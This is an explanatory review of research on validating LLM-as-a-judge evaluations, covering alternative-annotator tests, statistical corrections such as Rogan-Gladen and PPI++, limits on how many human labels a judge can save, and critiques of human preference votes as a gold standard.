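Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on eight of them, but none passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, the collection of summaries that Narayanan used. When four labelled examples were added to the prompt, two models passed on SummEval. That left MT-Bench as the only dataset on which no model passed with any prompt.

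GPT-4o failed the new test on MT-Bench, matching the majority on 68% of items and not winning against any of the three annotators. This is a little surprising, because Zheng and colleagues found on MT-Bench that GPT-4, an earlier model, agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. The two findings are compatible, though, because a judge can fail when there is too little data to rule out that it is worse than people. The data were limited here, with only 120 qualifying items, most of them labeled by just two people. Setting one person aside then left only one to compare the judge with.

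Results also differed between criteria within one dataset. When describing photographs of skin lesions, every model that could read images passed on features related to colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. When assessing chatbot replies to queer teenagers, all six models passed on sensitivity, but all six failed on four of the other nine criteria. Testing each task may therefore mean testing each question the judge has to answer.

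A poor judge can also pass the test. In SummEval, 89% of the majority scores for factual consistency are 5 out of 5, so a judge that gave every summary a 5 would tie on most items and pass. Mistral-7B, a small open model, passed on consistency, apparently because it also gave mostly 5s. The correlation between its scores and people's across the four criteria was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues recommend giving rare labels more weight when the labels are this lopsided. A mediocre judge can also pass by beating weak annotators, so the researchers want everyone who uses the test to report how well the annotators agreed.

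Other researchers have begun to use the test, often on small samples. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) had three graduate students label 74 questions of one type and 72 of another, and the judge passed on both. *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a study of the inner workings of language models, used samples of 58 and 29 items. On one of that study's tasks, the judge beat all three annotators, although its average kappa with them was only 0.44. Someone who knew only that the judge had passed could easily overestimate how well it agreed with people.

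### When annotators label different items

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to label many of the same items. Preference data are rarely collected this way. Many people each contribute a few judgments, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removed this requirement. The team includes all three designers of the earlier test. The new version doesn't use annotators' identities, but it still needs at least three labels per item, so ordinary Chatbot Arena votes, with one voter per pair of answers, don't qualify.

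The test uses a standard technique called the bootstrap. A program draws a random sample of items from the dataset, in which some items appear several times and others not at all. For each item, it picks a panel of three human labels and makes a copy in which the judge's label replaces one of them. It then calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the human panels and for the mixed ones. The program repeats this process (300 times in the main experiments) to see how much the difference between the two alphas varies by chance. The judge passes if alpha falls by less than the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

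The margin is 10% of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha. If people have an alpha of 0.90, their disagreement is 0.10, so the judge may lower alpha to no less than 0.89. If their alpha is 0.20, the judge may lower it to 0.12. The test is more lenient where people disagree more, because some disagreement is natural in subjective tasks. The margin shrinks for panels of more than three, because one label has less effect on the total.

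Omar and colleagues chose the 10% figure using simulations in which they knew the right answer to every item and could make the judge more or less error-prone than the people. With 200 items, 98% of the judges that were better than the people passed, as did about 1% of the worse ones. With 100 items, 88% of the better judges passed. More of the better judges failed when items had only two possible labels, as they do in pairwise comparisons without ties. Even with 200 of these items, only 82% of the better judges passed.

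One of the real datasets, CIFAR-10H, also has correct answers to check against. In it, people sort small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks, and the average person is right 94% of the time. The researchers tried 45 combinations of model and prompt. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

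### Eighteen models on 20 datasets

The main experiment covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can handle every medium, which left 201 pairings of a judge with a dataset. Of these, 71 (35%) passed with a prompt that asked the judge to reason first. When Omar and colleagues counted the best result from up to five prompts for each pairing, 95 (47%) passed. The higher figure is probably a bit generous, since each judge had several attempts at the same items.

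Eleven of the 18 models were small open ones, which lowers the average. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with its best prompt, while GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 9 of 17 and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. Gemma 3 12B, an open model small enough to run on a good home computer, also passed on 8 of 17. Results depended more on the dataset than on the judge or prompt. The table gives alpha for people alone, then alpha after the most and least successful judges, using the reasoning prompt, each replaced one of the three labels.

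| Dataset | People alone | Best judge | Worst judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB: stars for a restaurant review | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10H: contents of a photograph | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Loneliness: how lonely a writer is | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Persuasion: how persuasive an argument is | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| MultiPref: which of two answers is better, and by how much | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

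On CEBaB, all 11 text judges passed, including one with only 3 billion parameters. They also raised alpha, so a panel of two people and a judge was more consistent than one of three people. Judges raised alpha in 49 of the 71 passes. For a task like this, hiring another crowd worker seems a waste of money.

On Loneliness, people agreed almost perfectly, and every judge failed. Even the best judge in the table lowered alpha by 0.29, when the limit was 0.01, so the strict margin does not explain the failures. All 11 judges did better with five labelled examples in the prompt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then reached 0.69. This suggests that the judges were partly using the five-point scale differently from the annotators. High agreement between people shows that they share a standard, but a judge may still be unable to infer it from written guidelines. Judges do not always fail when people agree closely,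 as CIFAR-10H shows.

The test is fairly cheap. Judges that passed with 300 items usually also passed with about 100, which takes about 300 human labels at three per item. Those labels would cost about $200 at the 2023 price for comparing summaries, and $1,200 to $9,600 at the rates that Yang and colleagues calculated for lawyers. A developer who needs tens of thousands of labels can easily afford this, but someone who needs 500 might as well use people for all of them. Developers also have to pay for a new test whenever they change the judge, prompt or task, because a pass covers only the combination tested.

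Whether a judge passes also depends somewhat on which test is used. Omar and colleagues ran both tests on the nine datasets that suited the older one and got the same result in 68 of 94 cases. On a dataset about irony, nine judges passed the new test and none passed the old one. On DICES-350, which covers the safety of chatbot conversations, four passed the new test and nine passed the old one. Neither dataset has right answers to check these results against, so nobody can say which test was correct.

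### When people barely agree

Both tests measure whether a judge can take a person's place, not whether the labels are worth having. The difference is largest for preferences. In four of the study's five datasets where people chose between generated outputs, human alpha was below 0.2: 0.12 for images and for web pages, 0.04 for videos and 0.01 for synthetic speech. The fifth, MultiPref, had an alpha of 0.28 and is the closest to the chatbot comparisons that most developers care about.

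A pass means little when human alpha is very low, because even a judge that labels at random can pass. Replacing one person in a panel of three with a random judge leaves only one of the three pairs with two people in it, so alpha falls to about a third of its value. An alpha of 0.60 falls to 0.20, far below the limit of 0.56, but an alpha of 0.04 falls only to about 0.01, which is above the limit of −0.06. In the simulations, a random judge never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when human alpha was below 0.05.

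Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2. Below that, a pass is still roughly correct, because replacing one nearly random label with another changes little. But the developer should probably find out why people disagree before deciding who should do the labelling.

These tests also can't detect errors that people and judges share. Bavaresco and colleagues warned more generally that a judge and an annotator may agree because they share a bias. Whether human preferences are worth matching is a separate dispute.

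### Minority views

A judge can do perfectly on the Alternative Annotator Test by always giving the majority's label. Calderon and colleagues prove that, on every item, such a judge matches the remaining annotators at least as well as the annotator set aside does. For most labelling jobs, developers want the majority's label. But Calderon and colleagues point out that in hate speech detection, the one annotator who notices a problem often belongs to an underrepresented group. They suggest giving extra weight to such annotators, or to items that a single person flagged.

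The newer test has the same property. Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group of annotators who disagreed about the right labels. Judges that followed the larger group usually passed, but those that followed the smaller group rarely did when that group was heavily outnumbered, even if they made fewer errors than the annotators.

Their remedy is to run the test separately within each group. They tried this on DICES-350, where 123 people of known age, education, gender and race labelled the same conversations. Four judges passed when the program drew panels from everyone, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13 demographic groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna failed among Latinx annotators, and Luna also failed in two other groups.

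Omar and colleagues conclude that these judges are misaligned with Latinx annotators in particular. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because all the failures were narrow and a judge that has to pass 13 tests may fail one by chance. Latinx annotators also agreed with each other more than any other group did, with an alpha of 0.25, so the judges had the smallest margin with that group. Still, a developer who needs a judge to reflect every group has more reason to trust the one that passed every test.

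Researchers who study disagreement may also want to reject a judge that makes a panel too consistent, because its labels would hide real differences of opinion. For them, Omar and colleagues offer an equivalence version of the test, in which a judge fails if it raises or lowers alpha by more than the margin. This version needs far more data. In simulations with 300 items, judges that were exactly as error-prone as the people passed only 52% of the time.

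## The case for keeping human labels and correcting the judge

The tests described above help a developer decide whether to replace people with a judge, but other researchers would use both. They would have the judge label every item and people label a random sample of them. The items with both kinds of label, called the calibration set, show how often and in which direction the judge is wrong, so the developer can correct the judge's overall result. On this view, a judge helps the developer learn more from a human sample, and it can do so even if it is clearly worse than people. The drawback is that the developer has to keep paying for human labels, and a judge usually reduces the number needed by less than half.

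### Working back from the error rates

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers are good, meaning people would accept them. A judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a lenient judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7.

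If 60 of a model's 100 answers are good, this judge accepts 54 of them. It also accepts 12 of the 40 bad ones, so the model appears to score 66%. If another model has 80 good answers, the judge accepts 72 of those and 6 of the 20 bad ones, for an apparent score of 78%. The weaker model looks better than it is, the stronger one looks worse, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 12. In general, if θ is the true share of good answers, then

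judge's share = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (judge's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction gives (0.66 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.60 for the first model and (0.78 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.80 for the second. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It also works for win rates, if "good" means that people prefer the model's answer to its opponent's.

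| True share of good answers | Share the judge accepts |
|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 78% |
| 100% | 90% |

The raw figure is right only for a model that happens to score 75%, however many answers the judge labels.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes for six older models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They estimated the judge's error rates from 10% of the votes, corrected its win rates on the other 90%, and repeated this for 100 random splits. The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average error close to zero. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

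The corrected score has a wide margin of error because the developer has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels. The correction in the example then divides by 0.6, which magnifies any error in those estimates, and a worse judge would make the denominator even smaller. With 200 human labels and a model whose true score is 60%, the margin of error is ±8.6 points, even if the judge labels an unlimited number of answers. Averaging the 200 human labels gives ±6.8 points, so the developer would be better off without this judge.

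Lee and colleagues worked out when using human labels to correct a judge beats using the same labels directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85%, and even that is enough only when the true score is near 50%. A judge with 90% on both is worth using for true scores between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. On AlpacaEval, where the judge's task was easier, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

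### Adding back the average error

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, gets by without sensitivity and specificity. It needs only the judge's average error:

estimate = judge's average on many items + (human average − judge's average on the human-labelled items)

Suppose the judge accepts 66% of 10,000 answers. People accept 61.5% of a random 200 answers from the same source, and the judge accepts 67.5% of those same 200. The judge's acceptance rate is therefore 6 points too high on average, so the estimated human acceptance rate for the 10,000 answers is 66 − 6 = 60%.

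The correction can also be understood as an adjustment to the human average of 61.5%. The judge's average score was 1.5 points higher on the 200 sampled answers than on the 10,000, so the sample was probably a bit better than typical. The method therefore lowers the human average by 1.5 points, to 60%. This removes some of the error due to chance in which answers were sampled, which is the main source of error in a small human sample.

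An inaccurate judge can add more noise than it removes. A refined version called PPI++ therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight calculated from the calibration set. If the judge is useless, the weight is about zero and the estimate is the human average. For the lenient judge in the example, the best weight is about 0.64, so the estimate comes down by about 1 point instead of 1.5.

Here are the margins of error for that judge, again with 200 human labels, a true score of 60% and unlimited judge verdicts:

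| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±8.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.3 points |

### The dispute over which correction to use

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this ordering holds beyond the example. In large samples, prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be. Rogan-Gladen's disadvantage is largest for poor judges. In simulations with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, its intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. Its estimates were also noticeably biased when people had labelled only 1% of the 2,000 items.

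The researchers then used real Arena votes on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and the calibration set was a random 10% of the votes. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. With the Rogan-Gladen correction they were 76 to 96 points wide, which is too wide to rule out much. Reporting the judge's raw win rate was worse still, because for three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, its interval never contained the true value in 1,000 random splits.

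However, PPI++ doesn't seem to have improved here on using the human votes alone. By the textbook formula, the 41 to 49 human votes in each calibration set would give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide without the judge. The lack of improvement fits the judges' low accuracy. Their sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is guessing and 2 is perfect.

Lee and colleagues accept that their method can have higher variance, but defend it because it can stay unbiased under a distribution shift, when the calibration set differs from the material under test. Suppose the developer collected the human labels last year, from a model with 80% good answers, and now wants to evaluate one with 60%. In both years, the lenient judge accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. It therefore accepts 78% of the old answers and appears to be 2 points too strict. Prediction-powered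 inference adds those 2 points to the judge's new figure of 66% and gets 68%, which is further from the truth than the raw figure. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gets 60%, because the judge's acceptance rates for good and bad answers haven't changed.

This defence requires the judge's error rates to be the same for both models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can happen when they differ. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, using the answer key in place of human labels. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers and moderately good on Qwen's.

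| Method | Gemma's estimated lead in biology | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one calibration set for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration sets | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration sets | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With a shared calibration set, the correction more than doubled the raw error, and the interval did not indicate that Gemma was the better model. PPI++ identified the better model but greatly overestimated its lead, and its interval just missed the true value. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave similar results.

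Fiedler recommends comparing the judge's accuracy on each model before sharing a calibration set, but that check may not be enough. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied, and the judge's accuracy did not differ significantly between them. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared labels still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

He also proves that PPI++ can't avoid this problem by reusing labels. For its estimate to stay unbiased when the labels come from another model, the weight has to be 1 divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which turns the method into the Rogan-Gladen correction. The choice therefore depends mostly on whether a developer can collect new labels for each model. If so, the developer should use PPI++, because labeling a fresh random sample of the material under test rules out a shift. If not, the developer has to assume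 that the judge is equally accurate on every model, and the biology results make that assumption look risky. Chen and colleagues leave distribution shift to later work, so the two sides have partly been discussing different situations.

Estimating the error rates also shows what is wrong with a judge. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses them to certify that a model's failure rate is below a set limit. The method calculates the share of answers the judge would flag if the failure rate were at the limit, then lowers that share to allow for uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 10% and the judge catches 90% of failures but also flags 5% of acceptable answers. At a true failure rate of 10%, it would flag 13.5% of answers. If 10,000 answers have judge labels and 500 others have human labels, the model passes when the judge flags less than about 11.7% of answers, which corresponds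 to a true failure rate of 7.9%.

If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, a failure rate of 9.3% would be low enough to pass. Feng and colleagues call the loss from not knowing them the "oracle gap". A test on the 500 human labels alone would require about 7.8%, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts add almost nothing in this example. With a judge that wrongly flags only 1% of acceptable answers, the limit rises to about 8.8%. The researchers acknowledge that prediction-powered methods are better at recognising models that deserve to pass, but accept this disadvantage because their own method helps developers choose a judge.

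### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated the most that any such correction can achieve. They assume that people label a random sample and that the method is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right answer on average. A judge can then make each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. This is a limit for every unbiased method, including ones nobody has invented yet, as long as it uses only the scores and not the content of the items. PPI++ reaches it when the judge labels an unlimited number of items.

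Without a judge, estimating a win rate near 50% to within 3 points takes about 1,067 human labels. The table shows the minimum number of human labels needed with a judge.

| ρ² | Value of one human label | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,067 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 960 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 747 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 534 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 320 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 107 |

Whether using the judge saves money depends on the prices. At ρ² = 0.3 the judge saves 320 human labels, which would cost $1,280 to $10,240 at the rates Yang and colleagues calculated for lawyers, but only about $214 at the 2023 crowd price of 67 cents each. An expensive judge that costs 8 cents a comparison and labels ten items for every human-labelled one would cost about $600 in total, so hiring more crowd workers would be cheaper.

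The main result of Dorner and colleagues concerns new models and assumes that the judge agrees with the true scores at least 50% of the time. If the judge agrees with the true scores no more often than the evaluated model gives good answers, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. Each human label combined with the judge's labels is then worth at most two human labels alone, however many items the judge labels.

A judge can be right most of the time and still be of limited use. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge makes 100 mistakes. If half of these are missed errors and half are false alarms, the judge flags 100 answers, only 50 of which are wrong. Then ρ² = 0.20, and each human label is worth 1.25 labels used without the judge. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers and all its mistakes are false alarms. Only half of the 200 answers it flags are then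 wrong, and each human label is worth 1.8. As the model improves, its errors become rarer and the judge's mistakes can more easily outnumber them.

The limit can be even lower. On yes-or-no questions, if the evaluated model correctly answers every question the judge does, and some others, each human label is worth at most 1.125 labels used without the judge. The judge then rejects an answer only when the judge itself is wrong, so every answer it rejects is correct.

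### MMLU and MT-Bench

Dorner and colleagues then measured ρ² on existing benchmarks. On MMLU, they replaced the answer key with the judge's answers and marked the other models against those. Almost every judge-model pair stayed below a factor of two, many of them well below. The only exceptions were leading models of 2024 judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 judging Llama 3 70B stayed below two, even though GPT-4 was the more accurate model.

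"Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier" measures the factor by which a judge's verdicts, corrected with human labels, reduce the number of human labels needed. On MT-Bench, the paper compares GPT-4's verdicts with the majority vote of the human experts, leaving out ties. The factor came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it stayed below two even when the strongest model tested judged Llama 2 7B.

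The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 405B as a judge that gave the probability it assigned to an answer instead of marking it right or wrong. This consistently increased the saving, but the saving factor stayed below two for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. It slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B.

These measurements are from 2024, but the limit is mathematical, so it also applies to newer judges. For human preferences, frequent disagreement between people and judges may be a more pressing problem. When a model wins about half its comparisons and the judge's errors are equally common in both directions, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. The judges in the data-analysis test by Sun and colleagues agreed with users on 66% to 67% of votes, so ρ² would be about 0.11, and a developer would still need about 950 of the 1,067 human labels.

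A more capable judge might not change this much, because people's votes are themselves inconsistent. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, two people agreed on 81% of the decisive first-answer votes. By the same formula, using a second person as the judge would make each label worth only about 1.6 labels. For each label to be worth more than two, a judge would have to agree with the votes more than 85% of the time.

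Dorner and colleagues add that high agreement does not guarantee a correct ranking or any saving. Their results also apply to cheap human labels. If crowd workers are less accurate than the model they assess, adding their labels can at most double the value of the expert labels.

### Ways around the limit

The factor-of-two limit does not apply when judging an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes only a fraction of the evaluated model's mistakes, the limit becomes 2 divided by that fraction. A judge with a quarter as many mistakes could in principle make each human label worth eight. A judge this accurate may be realistic for tasks such as checking whether a summary mentions a given fact, or where there is enough data to train a specialised judge. It seems less likely for the hardest questions, where a judge often has to solve the problem before it can tell a good answer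 from a bad one.

Judges can also save more human labels when the models under test are weak. If the judge that makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 answers, half of them missed errors and half false alarms, assesses a model that gets only 500 right, ρ² rises from 0.20 to 0.64, and each human label is worth 2.8 labels used without the judge. Developers often need to assess weaker models because they use smaller ones to save money, though these are not the models whose abilities are most uncertain.

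Better sampling might still reduce the number of human labels needed. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the items into groups, such as school subjects, and corrects the judge separately in each. This may help because a judge that is weaker overall can be stronger in some groups. Dorner and colleagues tested this on the 57 subjects of MMLU. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, the factor by which the judge reduced the need for human labels stayed below two in every subject. When Claude and Llama judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in 6 subjects with Claude as the judge and in 1 with Llama. Dividing the items helped in most subjects, but developers would still need many human labels. Developers can also choose which items people label instead of picking them at random.

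Earlier studies of prediction-powered inference also found limited gains. Dorner and colleagues report that the method rarely increased the effective sample size by more than 50% and never doubled it. So a developer who planned to collect 1,000 human labels might manage with 600 or 700, but probably not with 100.

### With only a few dozen human labels

Many developers have far fewer than 1,000 human labels, and several studies from 2026 test how well the corrections work with so few. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) estimated how many of the top four results in a product search were relevant. With 30 human-labelled searches alone, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding verdicts from Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, on 60,000 other searches reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled searches would give without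 the judge.

Nearly all of this gain came from the first 3,000 judged searches, or about 100 for each human-labelled one. The 60,000 verdicts cost $946, so 3,000 would have cost about $47. Claude 3 Haiku cost one-twelfth as much and reduced the standard error to 3.86, making the 30 human labels equivalent to about 40.

Divekar also used the method to rank three versions of a working search system, with 100 human labels and 8,400 judge labels. The judge alone could not separate the versions because it overrated all three, but the corrected estimates produced a clear ranking. A live test with customers confirmed the ranking, and the winning version raised daily sales by about 4%. This is encouraging evidence that the correction can improve real decisions, although it is only one case.

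When the judge labels fewer items, the saving is smaller. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a formula that takes this into account:

effective labels = human labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels / all items))

With 30 human labels and ρ² = 0.4, having the judge label 300 items makes the human labels worth about 47. If there are only 60 items in total, the human labels are worth about 38, and labelling the other 30 items by hand may be simpler.

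Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using from about ρ² = 0.4, where it multiplies the effective number of labels by roughly 1.5. Below 0.2 there is little or no gain. He advises at least 30 human labels for each model or prompt under comparison, and his software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15. He cites an earlier finding by Eyre and Madras that prediction-powered inference can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few of them. This is partly because the method has to estimate how much weight to give the judge's labels from the same few human labels, so Arawjo uses a more cautious weight when the calibration set is small.

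Even 15 labels per version can reveal a large bias. In one demonstration with simulated scores, a student tests whether new instructions improve an AI tool's feedback on 60 practice job interviews. The instructions improve the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shorten it, and the judge gives longer answers higher scores. The new version therefore looks 0.08 points worse in the judge's raw scores. The student can correct this bias without knowing that length is the cause. After the student scores 15 interviews under each version by hand, the corrected estimate is that the new version is 1.43 points better, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

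The correction works only if the human-labelled items are a random sample and nobody has used them to improve the judge's prompt, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is. If the judge happens to match people on every item in a small calibration set of, say, 30, the correction allows for no error on the rest. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items to each group, one that the judge scores slightly too high and one that it scores slightly too low.

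Some researchers accept a little bias in exchange for a more stable estimate, so the limit for unbiased methods does not apply to their work. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but constrain the judge's error rates to a plausible range. For example, if the judge caught 18 of 20 known failures, their method assumes that it catches between about 78% and 94% of all failures. If the true rate lies outside that range, the estimate will be somewhat off. In their experiments, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all items alike. A version that groups items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarcest.

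## The case against human preference as the standard

The researchers described so far all treat people's verdicts as the standard, but others doubt that standard. Some argue that many votes don't express a real preference, or that voters reward confidence and formatting more than quality. Others argue that people can no longer assess answers that require more knowledge than they have, or more than the few minutes they have for reading. If these critics are right, a judge can match the votes closely and still be bad at recognising good answers, and a judge that disagrees with the votes may be correct.

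### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some policy questions correlated only weakly from one interview to the next, which suggested that many of them had no settled opinion. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some annotators who assess a chatbot likewise have no view and answer only because the task requires it, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Others, they argue, construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind, or misread the task. A genuine preference should stay roughly the same over time and when the wording changes.

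The researchers looked for repeated questions in two datasets of human scores on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They chose these cases because the scores differed, so the figures don't show how common non-attitudes are. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of all 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical items.

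In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, although this analysis used only three such pairs. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

Random inconsistency would average out over many annotators, but Ghafouri and colleagues think this inconsistency is systematic. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't prove that the consistent annotators were right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the pattern. The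 researchers say it is unknown whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues' argument is weaker for pairwise comparisons, which most developers use. They accept that people probably have real preferences when one answer is clearly better. Both of their analyses use scores. Absolute verdicts on Chatbot Arena also shifted over time, while comparisons stayed fairly stable.

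No judge can predict random votes. If a fifth of votes were coin flips, a judge that matched all the others would still agree with people only 90% of the time. Random votes may be one reason annotators agree so little in many preference datasets. Consistent effects of wording are a bigger problem, because a judge could raise its agreement rate by learning them.

### Different questions under the same name

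Asking annotators the same question twice can't reveal every problem. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each can answer consistently, and their disagreement then shows that the instructions were unclear.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, broaden this criticism using measurement theory, which social scientists developed to measure abstract concepts such as democracy. A researcher defines the concept, chooses a procedure for scoring it, and collects scores. The scores are reliable if repeating the procedure gives the same result, and valid if they reflect the concept as defined. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

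Researchers usually defend judges by showing that their scores correlate with human scores. This correlation, which measurement theorists call convergent validity, is good evidence only if the human scores are themselves valid. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that they are, because researchers have defined criteria such as fluency inconsistently for decades and have often given annotators vague instructions.

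They illustrate the problem with SummEval. Its original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together, and the instructions defined fluency as whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Three later studies asked judges something different:

- One wrote its own definition, which also covered word choice, and used a scale from 1 to 3.
- Another kept the original definition but told the judge that one star meant "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. It used scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 100.
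- The third gave no definition and asked for either a choice between two summaries or a score from 1 to 10.

If a judge and the annotators get different instructions, a correlation between their judgments partly compares answers to different questions. Researchers can fix this fairly easily by giving the judge the annotators' own instructions, as Bavaresco and colleagues did when those instructions were available.

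The deeper criticism, that the human scores may be invalid, is harder to answer, but it also weakens the evidence against judges, because failing to match invalid scores doesn't show that a judge is bad. Chehbouni and colleagues also base their case on a selection of well-known papers, most of them about older models. They still suggest using judges to spare people from labelling traumatic material or to evaluate longer, more realistic conversations.

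Researchers can also test a judge's validity without asking which answer people prefer. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests judges on small edits to texts, some of which change what the text claims while others change only its tone. Human annotators established which way each change in meaning should move the verdict. A valid judge should respond to the changes in meaning and ignore the changes in tone. Seven judges scored 0.945 out of 1 for ignoring changes in tone, but only 0.319 for responding to changes in meaning. They usually noticed when a claim became broader, but mostly missed it when a claim became more certain.

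### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers rate the overall quality of 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and another group mark ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

The error labels were also flawed. As a check, the researchers sometimes paired an answer with a prompt it was not written for. Annotators correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though changing the prompt does not affect whether a statement is true. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression of an answer and let it influence their ratings on every criterion.

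The researchers told models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, without telling the annotators. They carefully checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

| Style | Answers in which crowd workers found factual errors | Answers in which the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

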